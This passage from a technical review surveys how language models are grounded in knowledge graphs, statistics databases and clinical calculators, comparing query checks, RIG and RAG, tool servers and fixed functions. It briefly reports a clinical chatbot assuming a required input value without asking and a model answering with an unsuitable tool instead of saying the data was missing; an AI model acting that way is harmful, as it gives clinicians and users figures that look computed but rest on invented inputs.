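Ambiguity probably accounts for some of the drop. For the generated questions, Orzechowski and colleagues ran plausible alternative readings against the database. If the answer changed, they either specified the question's scope or left the question out. This makes the test of query writing fair, but it removes the kind of error StatGPT's users are most likely to meet. The human-written questions also need longer queries. The 95.6% therefore applies to clear questions with fairly simple answers, and a request for a single population figure is closer to those than to a biologist's research question.

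Readable names in the database also help. When Orzechowski and colleagues replaced the names in Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, with meaningless codes, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 68.3%, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, fell from 92.1% to 30.0%. Yet Sonnet answered every generated question correctly on a private graph with nearly a billion triples. This suggests a model can work with a database it has never seen if the names in it have some meaning.

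### What an ontology catches

A wrong query often runs without an error, so developers have looked for an automatic check that does not need the correct answer. One option is to use an ontology, a formal list of the types of thing in a knowledge graph and the relations allowed between them. For example, it may state that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person. Software can check each query against these rules and have the model try again if the query breaks one, such as by asking for a city's birth date.

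Orzechowski and colleagues use questions about Dublin to illustrate the possible outcomes of the check. For "When was Dublin founded?", a model might look up Dublin's birth date. The rules forbid this, so the check flags the query, although running it would have returned nothing anyway. For "What is the population of Dublin?", the model writes a correct query, but the check flags it because the ontology's compilers never listed "population" as a relation. For "Who founded Dublin?", the model fetches everyone born in Dublin. The query passes because people have birthplaces and Dublin is a place, but the user gets a list of names that doesn't answer the question.

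To measure how often each outcome occurs, the researchers ran several checks on the seven models' answers about UniProt. Of these answers, 3,383 contained a query that software could check:

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Try again if the query returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| UniProt's published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Ontology that software derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
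| The same model reviews its own answer | 40.3% | 16.2% |

About 15.5% of the answers were wrong. In 1,000 answers, the published ontology would flag about 29 of the 155 wrong ones and 142 of the 845 correct ones. Only 17% of the flagged answers would be wrong, barely better than flagging answers at random.

Two people examined a sample of the false alarms by hand. In all 28 cases where they agreed on the cause, either the ontology did not list a term that the data used, or the check treated missing information as a violation. Rhea's ontology omits four relations that the data uses at least 15,000 times each. Publishers write ontologies to describe their data to people and programs. Small omissions do little harm for that purpose, but they matter when software uses the ontology to reject answers.

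The errors that the checks missed matter more for lookups. When the researchers changed the meaning of a correct query but kept its form, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum, the published ontology caught none of the 245 altered queries. Among real wrong answers that no check flagged, the two reviewers agreed on the type of error in 41 cases, and in 34 of these the query followed the wrong relations or applied the wrong filter. An ontology check compares the query with the rules, not with the question, so it cannot detect a valid query that answers a different question. The same limit would apply to a population query that selects POP_URBAN.

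A reviewing model sees the question as well as the answer, and one caught all 41 changes of meaning that it judged. But one retry of the real answers it flagged corrected 40 wrong answers and spoiled 83 correct ones. Retries after the published ontology's flags corrected 28 answers and spoiled five. For the model with the best result, the ontology check raised accuracy by one percentage point.

Developers can reasonably start with the simplest check, which is to have the model try again when a query returns nothing. This check almost never flags a correct answer, but it finds few errors, because nearly all the models' real mistakes came from queries that returned plausible results. Developers also need to limit how far the model can loosen the query when it retries, or the check will encourage the near matches described above.

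### Checking answers picked from a graph

Some systems skip writing a query and instead fetch the part of a knowledge graph around the things the question mentions, then let the model pick the answer from it. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the model would receive Australia, its neighbours in the graph and the links between them, and should pick Canberra. It may still choose wrongly by misreading a link or relying on what it learned in training instead of the graph.

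In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a small separate network to detect such errors. It receives the fetched part of the graph, with marks on the items the question mentions and those the model picked. An extra point represents the question and connects to the items it mentions. The network passes information along the links so that each item's representation reflects its surroundings, then estimates the probability that each picked answer is wrong. Unlike an ontology check, the network takes the question into account.

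The researchers tested it on two English sets of questions, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, and a Polish one, PUGG, with answers from Meta's Llama-4-Scout. Here F1 measures how well the detector finds wrong answers, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test set | KG-Guard | Calling every answer wrong | Llama's answers before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 82.0 | 65.9 | 59.5 | 72.5 |
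| ComplexWebQuestions | 87.4 | 83.5 | 57.2 | 71.7 |
| PUGG | 84.3 | 83.5 | 53.1 | 67.2 |

The third column matters because Llama made so many errors. About 72% of the answers it picked on ComplexWebQuestions were wrong, so a detector that calls everything wrong finds every error, is right 72% of the time and gets an F1 of 83.5. KG-Guard's lead over that trivial rule is large on WebQSP and under one point on PUGG. F1 somewhat understates KG-Guard's advantage, since the trivial rule can't rank answers by how doubtful they are. On a measure that rewards such ranking, KG-Guard scored 90.0 on PUGG against 71.6.

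The two right-hand columns, which show the F1 of the answers themselves, are better evidence that the detector is useful. Sawczyn and colleagues told Llama which of its answers KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again up to five times. F1 rose by 13 to 14.5 points, mostly after the first retry. The share of questions with a fully correct set of answers rose from 43% to 60% on WebQSP and by similar amounts on the other datasets. A stronger model would start with fewer errors and so have less to gain.

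The method needs training examples with known correct answers, and the researchers trained a separate detector for each combination of answering model and retrieval method. The method also cannot make up for poor retrieval. If the part of the graph given to the model does not contain Canberra, KG-Guard may flag Sydney and then Melbourne, but the retries cannot find the right answer because they search the same part of the graph.

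## Fetching statistics before or while the answer is written

After a query returns a figure, software can supply it before the model starts writing the answer (RAG) or while the model writes (RIG). *Knowing When to Ask*, published in September 2024 by Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues at Google, tested both methods on the same database and the same 101 questions. It is still the clearest side-by-side test of the two, although the models are now old and several of the published numbers are easy to misread.

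### The database and its plain-English interface

Data Commons is a free, open knowledge graph that Google assembles from the statistics of census bureaus, health ministries, the United Nations and similar bodies. In 2024 it held more than 250 billion data points. Its staff had spent years converting the sources to one shared vocabulary, so that a program can compare a World Health Organization series with a census table, for example. The collection had over 180,000 statistical variables for the United States, far fewer for other rich countries and fewer still for the rest of the world.

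Data Commons also accepts questions in ordinary English, and both experiments relied on this. Software picks out the variable, the place and any operation, fits them into one of a fixed set of templates, and sends the database a formal query. Radhakrishnan and colleagues let the model write English instead of SQL for two main reasons. The database has millions of variables, and teaching a model all their codes would take too many resources. Rephrasing the sentence it is already writing is also easier for the model than composing a formal query.

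They add that there are "no fears of hallucinations" at this step, because the language model only translates the question into a query and never handles the data. A mistranslated question can still return the wrong statistic, and in their tests mistranslation was the most common cause of wrong values.

### How the RIG system worked

The RIG system needed a model that flags its own figures, so the researchers created one by fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They began with about 700 statistical questions and the answers that Gemma, Google's family of small open models, gave to them. For the roughly 400 answers that contained statistics, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, inserted a database question beside each figure, and people corrected the results. One correction added "around the world" to a question about extreme poverty that named no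 place. The researchers then fine-tuned two Gemma models on these examples, one with 7 billion weights (7B) and one with 27 billion (27B).

To give the population of California, an ordinary model writes "39 million". The fine-tuned model writes a bracket that contains the question "What was the population of California in 2020?" followed by "39 million". Software finds the bracket, sends the question to Data Commons, receives a value and a source, and removes the question from the text before the user sees it.

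The model never receives the returned value, so it continues writing as if its own 39 million were correct. *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons* (Chen and Ramaswami, 2024), Google's blog post on the work, lists this as a drawback because the model doesn't use the new number in later reasoning or follow-up questions. In a mild case of the problem, a sample answer in the paper puts renewables at "over 18.71%" of global energy consumption, up from "around 16.87%" in 2000. "Over" and "around" suit a rounded number from memory but read oddly next to a value with two decimals.

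### When replacing a figure helps

Of the 101 test questions, 96 concerned public statistics and 22 of those were complex, such as which counties with a median age over 40 have the highest asthma rates. The other five had nothing to do with statistics (one asked for a haiku about data), and the researchers included them to check that fine-tuning had done no harm elsewhere. People who knew Data Commons well graded each figure, consulting the websites of statistical agencies where necessary. The results cover only the figures for which the database returned a value:

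| | 7B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Figures compared | 366 | 114 |
| Database value right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own value right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Suppose software replaces every one of these figures with the database value. Call the share of figures the database gets right D, the share the model gets right M, and the share both get right B. Replacement moves accuracy from M to D. Where both values are right or both are wrong, nothing changes, so the gain depends only on the cases in which one is right and the other isn't:

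gain = D − M = (D − B) − (M − B)

Here D − B is the share of figures that only the database had right, and M − B is the share that only the model had right. An override therefore helps only if it corrects more figures than it makes wrong. For the 27B model, the database alone was right in 58.8 − 9.7 = 49.1% of cases and the model alone in 16.7 − 9.7 = 7.0%, so overriding would gain 42.1 percentage points. It would correct 56 figures and make 8 wrong. For the 7B model, it would correct 203 and make 10 wrong.

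The database is right 58.8% of the time, so by the same formula, always replacing a model's answers with the database's lowers accuracy if the model already gets more than 58.8% of the same figures right. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions in Artificial Analysis's recall test correctly. Those are different questions, but if a model did as well on these statistics, always replacing its answers would lower its accuracy from 79% to 58.8%. That would add about 20 wrong figures in every hundred, each attributed to an official source.

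The 58.8% depends on more than the database, however. In about 7% of cases for both models, the model's question did not properly describe its own figure, and a stronger model would write better questions. The larger problem was the interface, which returned an unsuitable statistic for 26.5% of the 7B model's figures and 21.1% of the 27B model's, often because the closest match was missing from the data. Better questions would do little to fix that. For a newer system, both D and M would have to be measured again before anyone could say whether to override it.

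### Replacing the number or showing both

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe software that shows both the model's number and the database's number, with the source, so the user can compare them. Chen and Ramaswami describe software that automatically replaces the model's number. The sample answer in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' paper gives only one number for each statistic, with a footnote, which looks more like replacement.

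Replacing the model's figure with the database value gives the user a correct figure 58.8% of the time with the 27B model. If the software shows both, a reader who always picked the correct one would do better, but only up to D + M − B, or 65.8%. Real readers would do worse than that, because they have little to judge by except the citation, and the database value has a citation whether or not it answers the question. Showing both does at least reveal that the two sources disagree. Radhakrishnan and colleagues left for later work the design of the display, including highlighted differences and notes that appear under the cursor.

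They also asked independent raters to compare RIG answers with those of the untuned models. The raters preferred RIG in 62% of cases for the 7B model and 76% for the 27B model. The researchers suspect that people like answers with statistics, and the RIG answers also had footnotes. About two in five of the database values were wrong, so these preferences are poor evidence of accuracy.

Fine-tuning may also have made the starting point look worse than it was. The 4.9% and 16.7% are for figures that the fine-tuned models wrote, and fine-tuning seems to have made the models state more figures. The untuned Gemma answered the renewables question almost entirely in words. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think the tuned 7B model was also more prone to hallucination. The original model would probably not have made some of the errors that the database corrected.

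### How many figures the database covered

The override cannot correct a figure that the database lacks. According to the paper's text, only about 23–24% of the models' questions got a response from Data Commons, but its tables show higher rates. The 7B model wrote 793 questions and got 366 values back (46%), while the 27B model wrote 407 and got 114 (28%). The paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The most common reason for a missing value was that Data Commons had no suitable dataset, which was the case for 30.0% of the 7B model's questions and 36.6% of the 27B model's.

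A model's gain over all the figures it flagged can be calculated from the tables by multiplying its coverage, the share of those figures with a database value, by its gain on the covered figures. This is 28% × 42.1, or about 12 points, for the 27B model and about 24 points for the 7B model. The headline rise from 17% to 59% is correct for the 27B model's 114 covered figures, but the other 293 figures it flagged had no database value.

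The four outcome shares (only the database right, only the model right, both right, both wrong) also add up to only 93% for each model. This leaves out 26 figures for the 7B model and 8 for the 27B model. These counts match the number of figures with an irrelevant question, so graders may have set those figures aside, although the paper also lists irrelevant questions as a cause of both values being wrong. The conclusion holds either way, since replacement would correct 56 figures and spoil 16 even if the 27B model had been right and the database wrong on all eight missing ones.

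With 114 figures, the 58.8% has a margin of error of about nine points. The true uncertainty is larger, because figures in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The paper also gives two accounts of who did the grading. It describes the graders in the RIG test as outside the author team, but lists as a limitation that the team carried out most of the evaluations. A careful repeat could shift any of these percentages but would be unlikely to reverse a result of 56 against 8.

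### How the RAG system worked

In the RAG system, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with either 9 or 27 billion weights turns the user's question into as many as 25 simple questions for the database, but it does not write the answer. The researchers trained it on 635 examples that Gemini 1.5 Pro had drafted and people had edited. Each simple question asks for a measure in one place, for the same measure in every county or state within a place, or for how the measure has changed over time.

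One example in the instructions to Gemini uses the question "Do specific health conditions affect the richer California counties?" The model's list should contain questions about median income, median house prices and the rates of 13 health conditions, all by county. Data Commons returns a table for each question it can answer. Software adds the tables to the user's original question and sends both to an untuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, which writes the reply. Across a set of synthetic questions, this input averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000, so the method needs a model that can take in very long texts.

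The researchers also tried giving the question-writing model a full list of the variables in Data Commons, so that it would ask only for data that existed. This worked worse because a request about the "healthiest countries", for example, matches many variables, and the model chose badly among them.

### Accurate figures and weaker conclusions

| | 9B question writer | 27B question writer | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone |
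|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions answered with statistics | 24% | 29% | 9% |
| Figures quoted | 210 | 190 | 28 |
| Quoted figures accurate | 98.6% | 98.9% | 39% |
| Inferences drawn from the figures | 82 | 123 | not measured |
| Inferences accurate | 71.9% | 76.4% | not measured |
| Inferences incorrect | 6.1% | 19.5% | not measured |
| Inferences the data did not support | 22.0% | 4.1% | not measured |

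The 99% measures how faithfully Gemini copied figures from the table the system had retrieved, so a figure copied correctly from the wrong table still counted as accurate. Gemini on its own had no table, so the graders must have compared its 28 figures with some other source. In the RIG test, which used the same interface, between a fifth and a quarter of the returned values were wrong for the question. The scores of 99% for RAG and 59% for RIG therefore don't show that RAG was better by that margin. The RAG result does show that a model given the right number will nearly always copy it correctly, even from a very long input.

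Conclusions from those numbers were much less reliable. Some of the faulty inferences were calculations. Ordinary software can find the five countries with the highest value without error by sorting a column and taking the first five rows, but the system had no step for this. Gemini had to rank the countries while generating the answer, and it sometimes left out a country that belonged in the top five. Another test question was whether US states with a lot of coal-fired power also have high rates of a chronic lung disease. A formula could also make this comparison, which involves two columns of fifty numbers.

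Other faulty inferences were errors of interpretation. In one, Gemini inferred a large population of young professionals and families from a median age of 35. No sorting routine would catch that, because the number is right but is not enough to support the conclusion.

The same Gemini model wrote the answers in both versions of the system, yet incorrect inferences were three times as common in one and unsupported ones five times as common in the other. The two versions retrieved different tables, and graders may not have distinguished "incorrect" from "unsupported" consistently. About a quarter of inferences were faulty in each version. With the 27B question writer, an answer that used the data contained about four inferences on average. If each had a 76.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about a third of the answers would contain no faulty inference. Mistakes probably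 cluster in the harder answers, so the real share without a faulty inference is likely higher, but a user could still easily get accurate figures and a false ranking.

More than 70% of the test questions got no statistics from the database. With the smaller question-writing model, the most common cause was that its questions to Data Commons were incomplete or wrong (40.3% of these cases). With the larger one, it was a lack of relevant data (43.1%). In roughly one case in ten, Gemini received the tables but did not use them. Raters compared the RAG answer with Gemini's own only when the RAG answer used the data, and they preferred it in 92% of 24 cases with the smaller model and 100% of 29 cases with the larger.

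Chen and Ramaswami point out that RAG lets developers swap the model that writes the answer for a newer one without retraining. RIG leaves the user's prompt unchanged and works with any kind of question, but it needs its own specialised training data. Google released the fine-tuned models as DataGemma for academic and research use. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought the training sets should grow from hundreds of examples to hundreds of thousands or millions.

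### A server for any AI agent

In September 2025, Google released a Data Commons server that uses the Model Context Protocol. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) presents it as a way to reduce hallucinations without requiring developers to learn the database's own interfaces. Any model that can make tool calls can use the server without fine-tuning. At first, developers had to run it on their own machines, which some high-security environments did not allow. In February 2026, Google began hosting a free version (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*).

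Data Commons' documentation, *Query data interactively with an AI agent*, lists six tools. Two search for available variables, and one returns details such as sources and dates. The other three fetch values for a place, for all the places within a larger one, or for pairs of places, such as rice exports from Sri Lanka to Australia. To rank the economies of Eastern Europe, an agent can search for GDP variables, check which years each one covers, and then fetch the chosen series for every country in one call. Unlike the RIG model, the agent has the values before it writes the sentence. It can also check the results and make further queries, which the RAG system cannot do.

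None of the six tools can sort, divide or compute correlations, though. Moscoe's example questions include one about the correlation between unemployment and obesity rates in US states. The server can supply both columns of numbers, but the agent has to run code to compute the correlation or estimate it in its text, as Gemini 1.5 Pro had to do in 2024. The documentation advises users to double-check responses.

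Neither Shah nor Moscoe gives accuracy figures. The nearest published test is of a different Google system that uses Data Commons as one of many tools. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, a Gemini-based agent for geographical questions, and compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, consult Google Maps and run code. On 100 fill-in-the-blank questions, with partial credit for numerical answers close to the correct value, the agent scored 0.82 out of 1 overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50.

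The most relevant part covers people and communities, the area where the agent would draw on Data Commons most:

| Questions about people and communities | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and code | Agent with specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact (20 questions) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Analysing data (20 questions) | 0.23 | 0.86 |

Web search was nearly good enough for single facts. It failed on questions such as which county of at least 3,000 people had the most PhD holders per head in 2022, which require a value for every county, a division and a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, so it probably had trouble getting all the data. The test can't isolate what Data Commons contributed, because the agent also had other data sources and specialised components. Bell and colleagues used only questions that public data could answer, so their test could hardly reveal the lack of coverage that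 limited the 2024 systems.

### When the model would otherwise decline

*L’ONU s’allie à Google pour préparer ses données mondiales* (Loupia, 2026) reported in September on a new United Nations statistics platform, built with Google, that AI agents can query directly. In a test by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, six language models averaged 21.2% accuracy on global development indicators. *ООН звертається до Google, щоб підготувати свої глобальні дані для агентів ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the test covered more than 133,000 answers from models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models are well behind the current best. Сизов also reports that about three in five answers contained no usable number, often because the model declined to give one. When UNICEF repeated the questions about two days later, models that gave a number both times gave the same one only about half the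 time.

If the 21.2% is the share of correct answers, these models were right roughly half the time when they gave a number. When a model refuses to answer, the override rule can't replace a correct figure with a wrong one, so every correct value from the database is a gain. But a wrong value replaces the refusal with a false statement, and the rule doesn't account for that harm.

In a US government pilot, described in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues built similar servers for two federal datasets, one of local health estimates and one of government spending, and tested them in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4. Without a server, the model gave no figures for the health questions and only told users how to find the data. With one, it answered all of them correctly. On the spending data, it answered 17 of 19 questions correctly (89.5%), and one of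 the two failures occurred because part of the government's service was down. In *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) described the result as an improvement "by 95%", but the report gives a rise of 77 percentage points, from 18% to 95%.

Three more spending questions needed data that the server's tools did not cover. Accuracy on these did not improve, and in some cases the model gave no answer without the server but used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer with it. Mendoza and colleagues suggest, but did not test, instructing models to decline questions outside a tool's scope or having the server report its limits instead of returning an incomplete answer.

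## Handing the arithmetic to explicit rules

The Data Commons server can fetch the population and area of every country in Eastern Europe, but it has no tool for dividing one by the other, so a calculation rule does the division. Population density is too simple to test the method well, and most published measurements of the method come from medicine. Doctors use formulas and scoring tables to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work or how likely a stroke is, and the reference website MDCalc offers more than 200 of them. Some need a dozen inputs, and a wrong result can change a patient's treatment.

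### From a question to a computed result

To calculate by tool call, the model picks a rule from a list that gives each rule's name, purpose and inputs, then fills in the inputs from the conversation or a document. Ordinary software runs the rule, and the model writes the result into its answer.

Software does only the third step, the calculation. The model can still pick the wrong rule, misread an input or miscopy the result. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes miscopied the sum after using Python to add long numbers.

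The rule can come from a person or from the model. A person can write and test a fixed function in advance, so that the model supplies only the inputs. The function applies the same formula every time, but it can answer only the questions that someone foresaw. Alternatively, the model can write a short program for each question, which software then runs. The model can attempt almost any question this way, but it has to get the formula right as well as the inputs, and someone has to make sure the program can't damage the machine that runs it.

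### A kidney formula by hand

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. The Cockcroft-Gault formula of 1976 estimates creatinine clearance, roughly the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. Doctors use it to set the doses of some drugs. As a fixed function it takes a few lines:

```python
def creatinine_clearance(age, weight_kg, creatinine_mg_dl, female):
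    result = (140 - age) * weight_kg / (72 * creatinine_mg_dl)
    return result * 0.85 if female else result
```

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate creatinine clearance for an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. The numerator is (140 − 87) × 48 = 2,544 and the denominator is 72 × 1.4 = 100.8, so his clearance is 25.2 mL/min.

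Suppose the note gives his weight as 106 pounds and the model enters 106 as kilograms. The function computes 53 × 106 ÷ 100.8 and returns 55.7. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is more than twice the true value. It is an ordinary figure for an older patient, so it doesn't look wrong. If a drug's label called for a lower dose below 30 mL/min, this man would wrongly get the full dose.

Other unit errors are easier to notice. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 1.4 mg/dL is about 124 in those units. A model that entered 124 as mg/dL would get a clearance of about 0.3 mL/min, which software could reject with a simple range check.

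The usual defence is to have the model supply each value with its unit and let software do the conversion. In *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), software checks before any calculator starts that every input is present and of the right type, that any category is one of the permitted options, and that the units match. A last step compares the inputs with the patient's record. The system described in *LabFactory* (2026) adds plausibility checks and sends inconsistent inputs back to the model for a second reading. When Zhao and colleagues removed their checks and the comparison with the record, the share of correct final results fell from 75.8% to 64.5% on 62 cases in which one calculator's output feeds another. These checks depend on the model copying the unit correctly. If the note says only "weight 106", the model has to guess the unit.

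An input can also have the right unit but come from the wrong day. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a note about a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic visit in July and 2.0 mg/dL in the emergency department in August. The question concerned the emergency admission, but the model used the July value. Because creatinine is in the formula's denominator, this doubled his calculated clearance from 30.3 to 60.6 mL/min. A unit or range check would not have caught the error.

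### The Michigan chatbot

Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, tested fixed functions in conversation. The University of Michigan team took the ten most popular calculators on MDCalc in December 2024 and wrote them as eleven Python functions, because one MDCalc page covers both body mass index and body surface area. For each function, they wrote a file describing its purpose, evidence, inputs and units.

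The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user writes a message, software finds the one description file that best matches it and sends the model that file, the conversation so far and the list of eleven functions. If the user wants a calculation, the model is meant to ask for any missing inputs and invite optional ones. It then requests the function, and an OpenAI feature guarantees that the request contains exactly the necessary inputs, with values of the right type. Python computes the result, and the model writes a reply with asterisks around the calculator's output. Because the model places the asterisks itself, they indicate that a number should have come from the calculator but don't prove that it did.

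The researchers wrote test conversations that deliberately left out necessary inputs, because doctors often don't give every value at the start. One used full sentences. Another asked for the same things in medical shorthand, such as "pt" for patient and "HTN" for hypertension. They ran each conversation five times and graded the replies by hand, comparing the chatbot with GPT-4o on its own:

| | GPT-4o alone | Chatbot with functions |
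|---|---|---|
| Correct replies, full sentences | 61.6% | 86.4% |
| Correct replies, shorthand | 62.0% | 79.2% |
| Wrong calculation results, full sentences | 16.8% | 0% |
| Wrong calculation results, shorthand | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Correct replies about what the calculators do | 75.2% | 100% |
| Correct replies about technical details | 21.0% | 100% |

The last two rows cover lookup questions, such as which inputs a calculator requires or which software version is running. The answers are in the description file. GPT-4o could not have known which version a laboratory in Michigan had installed, so its result of 21.0% is unsurprising.

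The chatbot gave no wrong results in full sentences but still failed on 13.6% of the messages, through five kinds of fault. In 4.0% of messages the model did not offer the user an optional input, and in 3.6% it asked for an optional input as if it were required. In 2.0% each, it stopped asking before it had everything it needed, failed to settle which of several calculators the user meant, or assumed a value for a required input without asking. The last fault is the most serious because the function may have calculated correctly from a number the model made up, which the researchers did not count as a wrong result. A feature that guarantees every input is present does not help the model when the user hasn't supplied one.

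All the wrong results in shorthand came from one rule, the Wells criteria for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Some items on this checklist require judgement, such as whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis. The model entered wrong values, and the function added them up correctly.

The reported times imply about 50 messages per conversation. The five runs repeated the same 50 messages, so they are not 250 independent tests, and a result of no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The reduction from 16.8% is too large to be chance, but the test doesn't show that such errors never happen. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was not accurate enough for clinical use. When calculating, the chatbot replied faster than GPT-4o alone, in 4.8 seconds against 7.7 for full sentences, but it cost about 3.6 cents per message against 1.5.

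### Picking the right rule from a long list

Eleven functions fit easily into a model's input. Kumar and colleagues cite OpenAI's advice to offer a model no more than 20 tools, but MDCalc has ten times that many. Zhao and colleagues had 77 calculators and added a search step that first narrows the list to 32. When the question named the calculator, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 99.6 out of 100 on F1 for choosing the right one with the search step, and 79.7 without it.

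Questions that state only a goal, such as assessing a patient's risk of stroke and of bleeding before starting a blood thinner, are harder. On these, the same model with the search step scored 60.0. People also find it difficult to choose the right calculator. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a multiple-choice test of which calculator suits a patient. OpenAI's o1 chose correctly in 66.0% of 100 questions, and two human annotators averaged 79.5%. Stronger models have come out since, but the result suggests that users who can name the rule should do so.

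### How much of the difficulty is the formula

For larger tests, researchers mostly use MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 collection of patient notes, each with a question that requires one of 55 calculators. *MedCalc-Bench*, the paper that introduced it, concluded that no model it tested, including GPT-4, was reliable enough for clinical use. An answer from a formula counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value, and a score from a checklist must match exactly.

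In a March 2026 audit, Krohn-Grimberghe observed that doctors don't memorise these formulas either. He added the relevant calculator's specification (its formula or scoring table and the units of its inputs) to the model's input and changed nothing else. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 cases. The accuracy of a related model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. Further instructions on how to read the note raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy by half a percentage point and lowered GLM-4.7's by one and a half.

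He then gave the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to GPT-5.2, with search and tools switched on, and it solved 140. From these results he divided the difficulty of the benchmark into three parts:

| Source of difficulty | Estimated share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Recalling the formula | about 30 points |
| Doing the arithmetic | 5 to 13 points |
| Reading the patient's values from the note | 3 to 5 points |

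The first figure is the best supported, because only the formula changed between the two runs. The arithmetic figure, 5 to 13 points, is the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is also better at reading, so some of that gap probably comes from reading rather than arithmetic. Krohn-Grimberghe describes GLM-4.6V's remaining errors as mostly misread values and imprecise arithmetic.

The starting figure of 51.9% is also doubtful as a measure of an unaided model. Both GLM models could run Python during the test, although nobody had asked them to, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V did so for some questions. This would explain why it beat its successor, whose 36.0% is close to the best published scores for models answering directly. If so, supplying the formula to a model with no tools could add well over 30 points, or somewhat less if Python also contributed to the higher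 scores. In either case, the conclusion that formula recall dominates still holds.

In one example of an arithmetic error from the audit, GLM-4.7, working without tools, calculated 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This 0.7% error is within the 5% tolerance and does harm only when combined with other small errors. A forgotten or outdated formula can by itself put the answer far outside the tolerance.

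### Fixed functions against code written on the spot

If the formula matters most, a developer can either build it into a function or hand it to the model and let the model write the program. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, compared these approaches in September 2026 on the same 1,100 cases. They had written fixed functions for 22 of the 55 calculators, which cover 440 cases. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, with 7 and 32 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

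| Method | 440 cases, 7B | 440 cases, 32B | All 1,100, 7B | All 1,100, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gets formula and inputs, does the sum in text | 83.6 | 91.5 | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| Model gets formula and inputs, writes a program | 84.2 | 98.6 | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Model gets neither, writes a program | 39.6 | 57.5 | 28.0 | 44.7 |
| Model reads inputs from the note, calls a fixed function | 97.1 | 97.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 |

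Where a function existed, it was by far the most accurate option for a model that had to read the note itself, with 97% of answers correct against 40% to 58% for a program written from memory. The comparison slightly favors the function, because the software told the model which calculator applied and which inputs it needed. Across all the cases, the functions reached only 39%, because the system gave no answer to the 660 questions that had no function. Raising that figure is a matter of effort, since each new function would cover 20 more cases.

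The larger model scored 7.1 points higher when it wrote a program than when it did the arithmetic in text. The smaller model gained 3.3 points, which could easily be chance, and Mistral-7B, another small model, scored 7.6 points lower with programs. Programs help only if the model can write working code. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, trained three small models to write programs for medical calculations and report gains of 20 to 30 points.

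In 6.7% of the smaller model's attempts, the program returned no usable answer, so a system could detect the failure and try something else. Another 18.0% ran but returned a wrong number, which is more dangerous because nothing signals the error. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues examined samples of these wrong answers and found two common mistakes, neither of which a tested function would make. The models often converted units that needed no conversion, although the software had supplied every input correctly. They also chose the neighbouring band of a scoring table, such as the points for ages 65 to 74 instead of 75 and over.

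They recommend using a tested function where one exists, a program where none does, and giving no answer where neither can be trusted. Given correct inputs, the 32B model answered 91.1% of all cases correctly using functions backed up by programs, barely more than with programs alone. The 7B model gained more from the combination, answering 81.6% correctly, compared with 75.3% using programs alone.

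### When the rule itself is wrong

A fixed function applies a mistake in its code as consistently as it applies a correct formula. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the 55 calculators that define the correct answers in MedCalc-Bench, so a model that answered an affected question correctly would have lost a point. In the Charlson index, which predicts survival from a patient's other illnesses, a programmer had typed "diease" for "disease" in an input name, so no patient got points for liver disease. The code for insulin resistance multiplied by a conversion factor instead of dividing by it. The converter for opioid doses used 0.13 for fentanyl patches instead of 2.4, which understates the dose about eighteenfold.

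Researchers had published these calculators at a leading conference, and many other researchers had used them. The original test answers had similar problems. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit in which three physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers without seeing the original answers.

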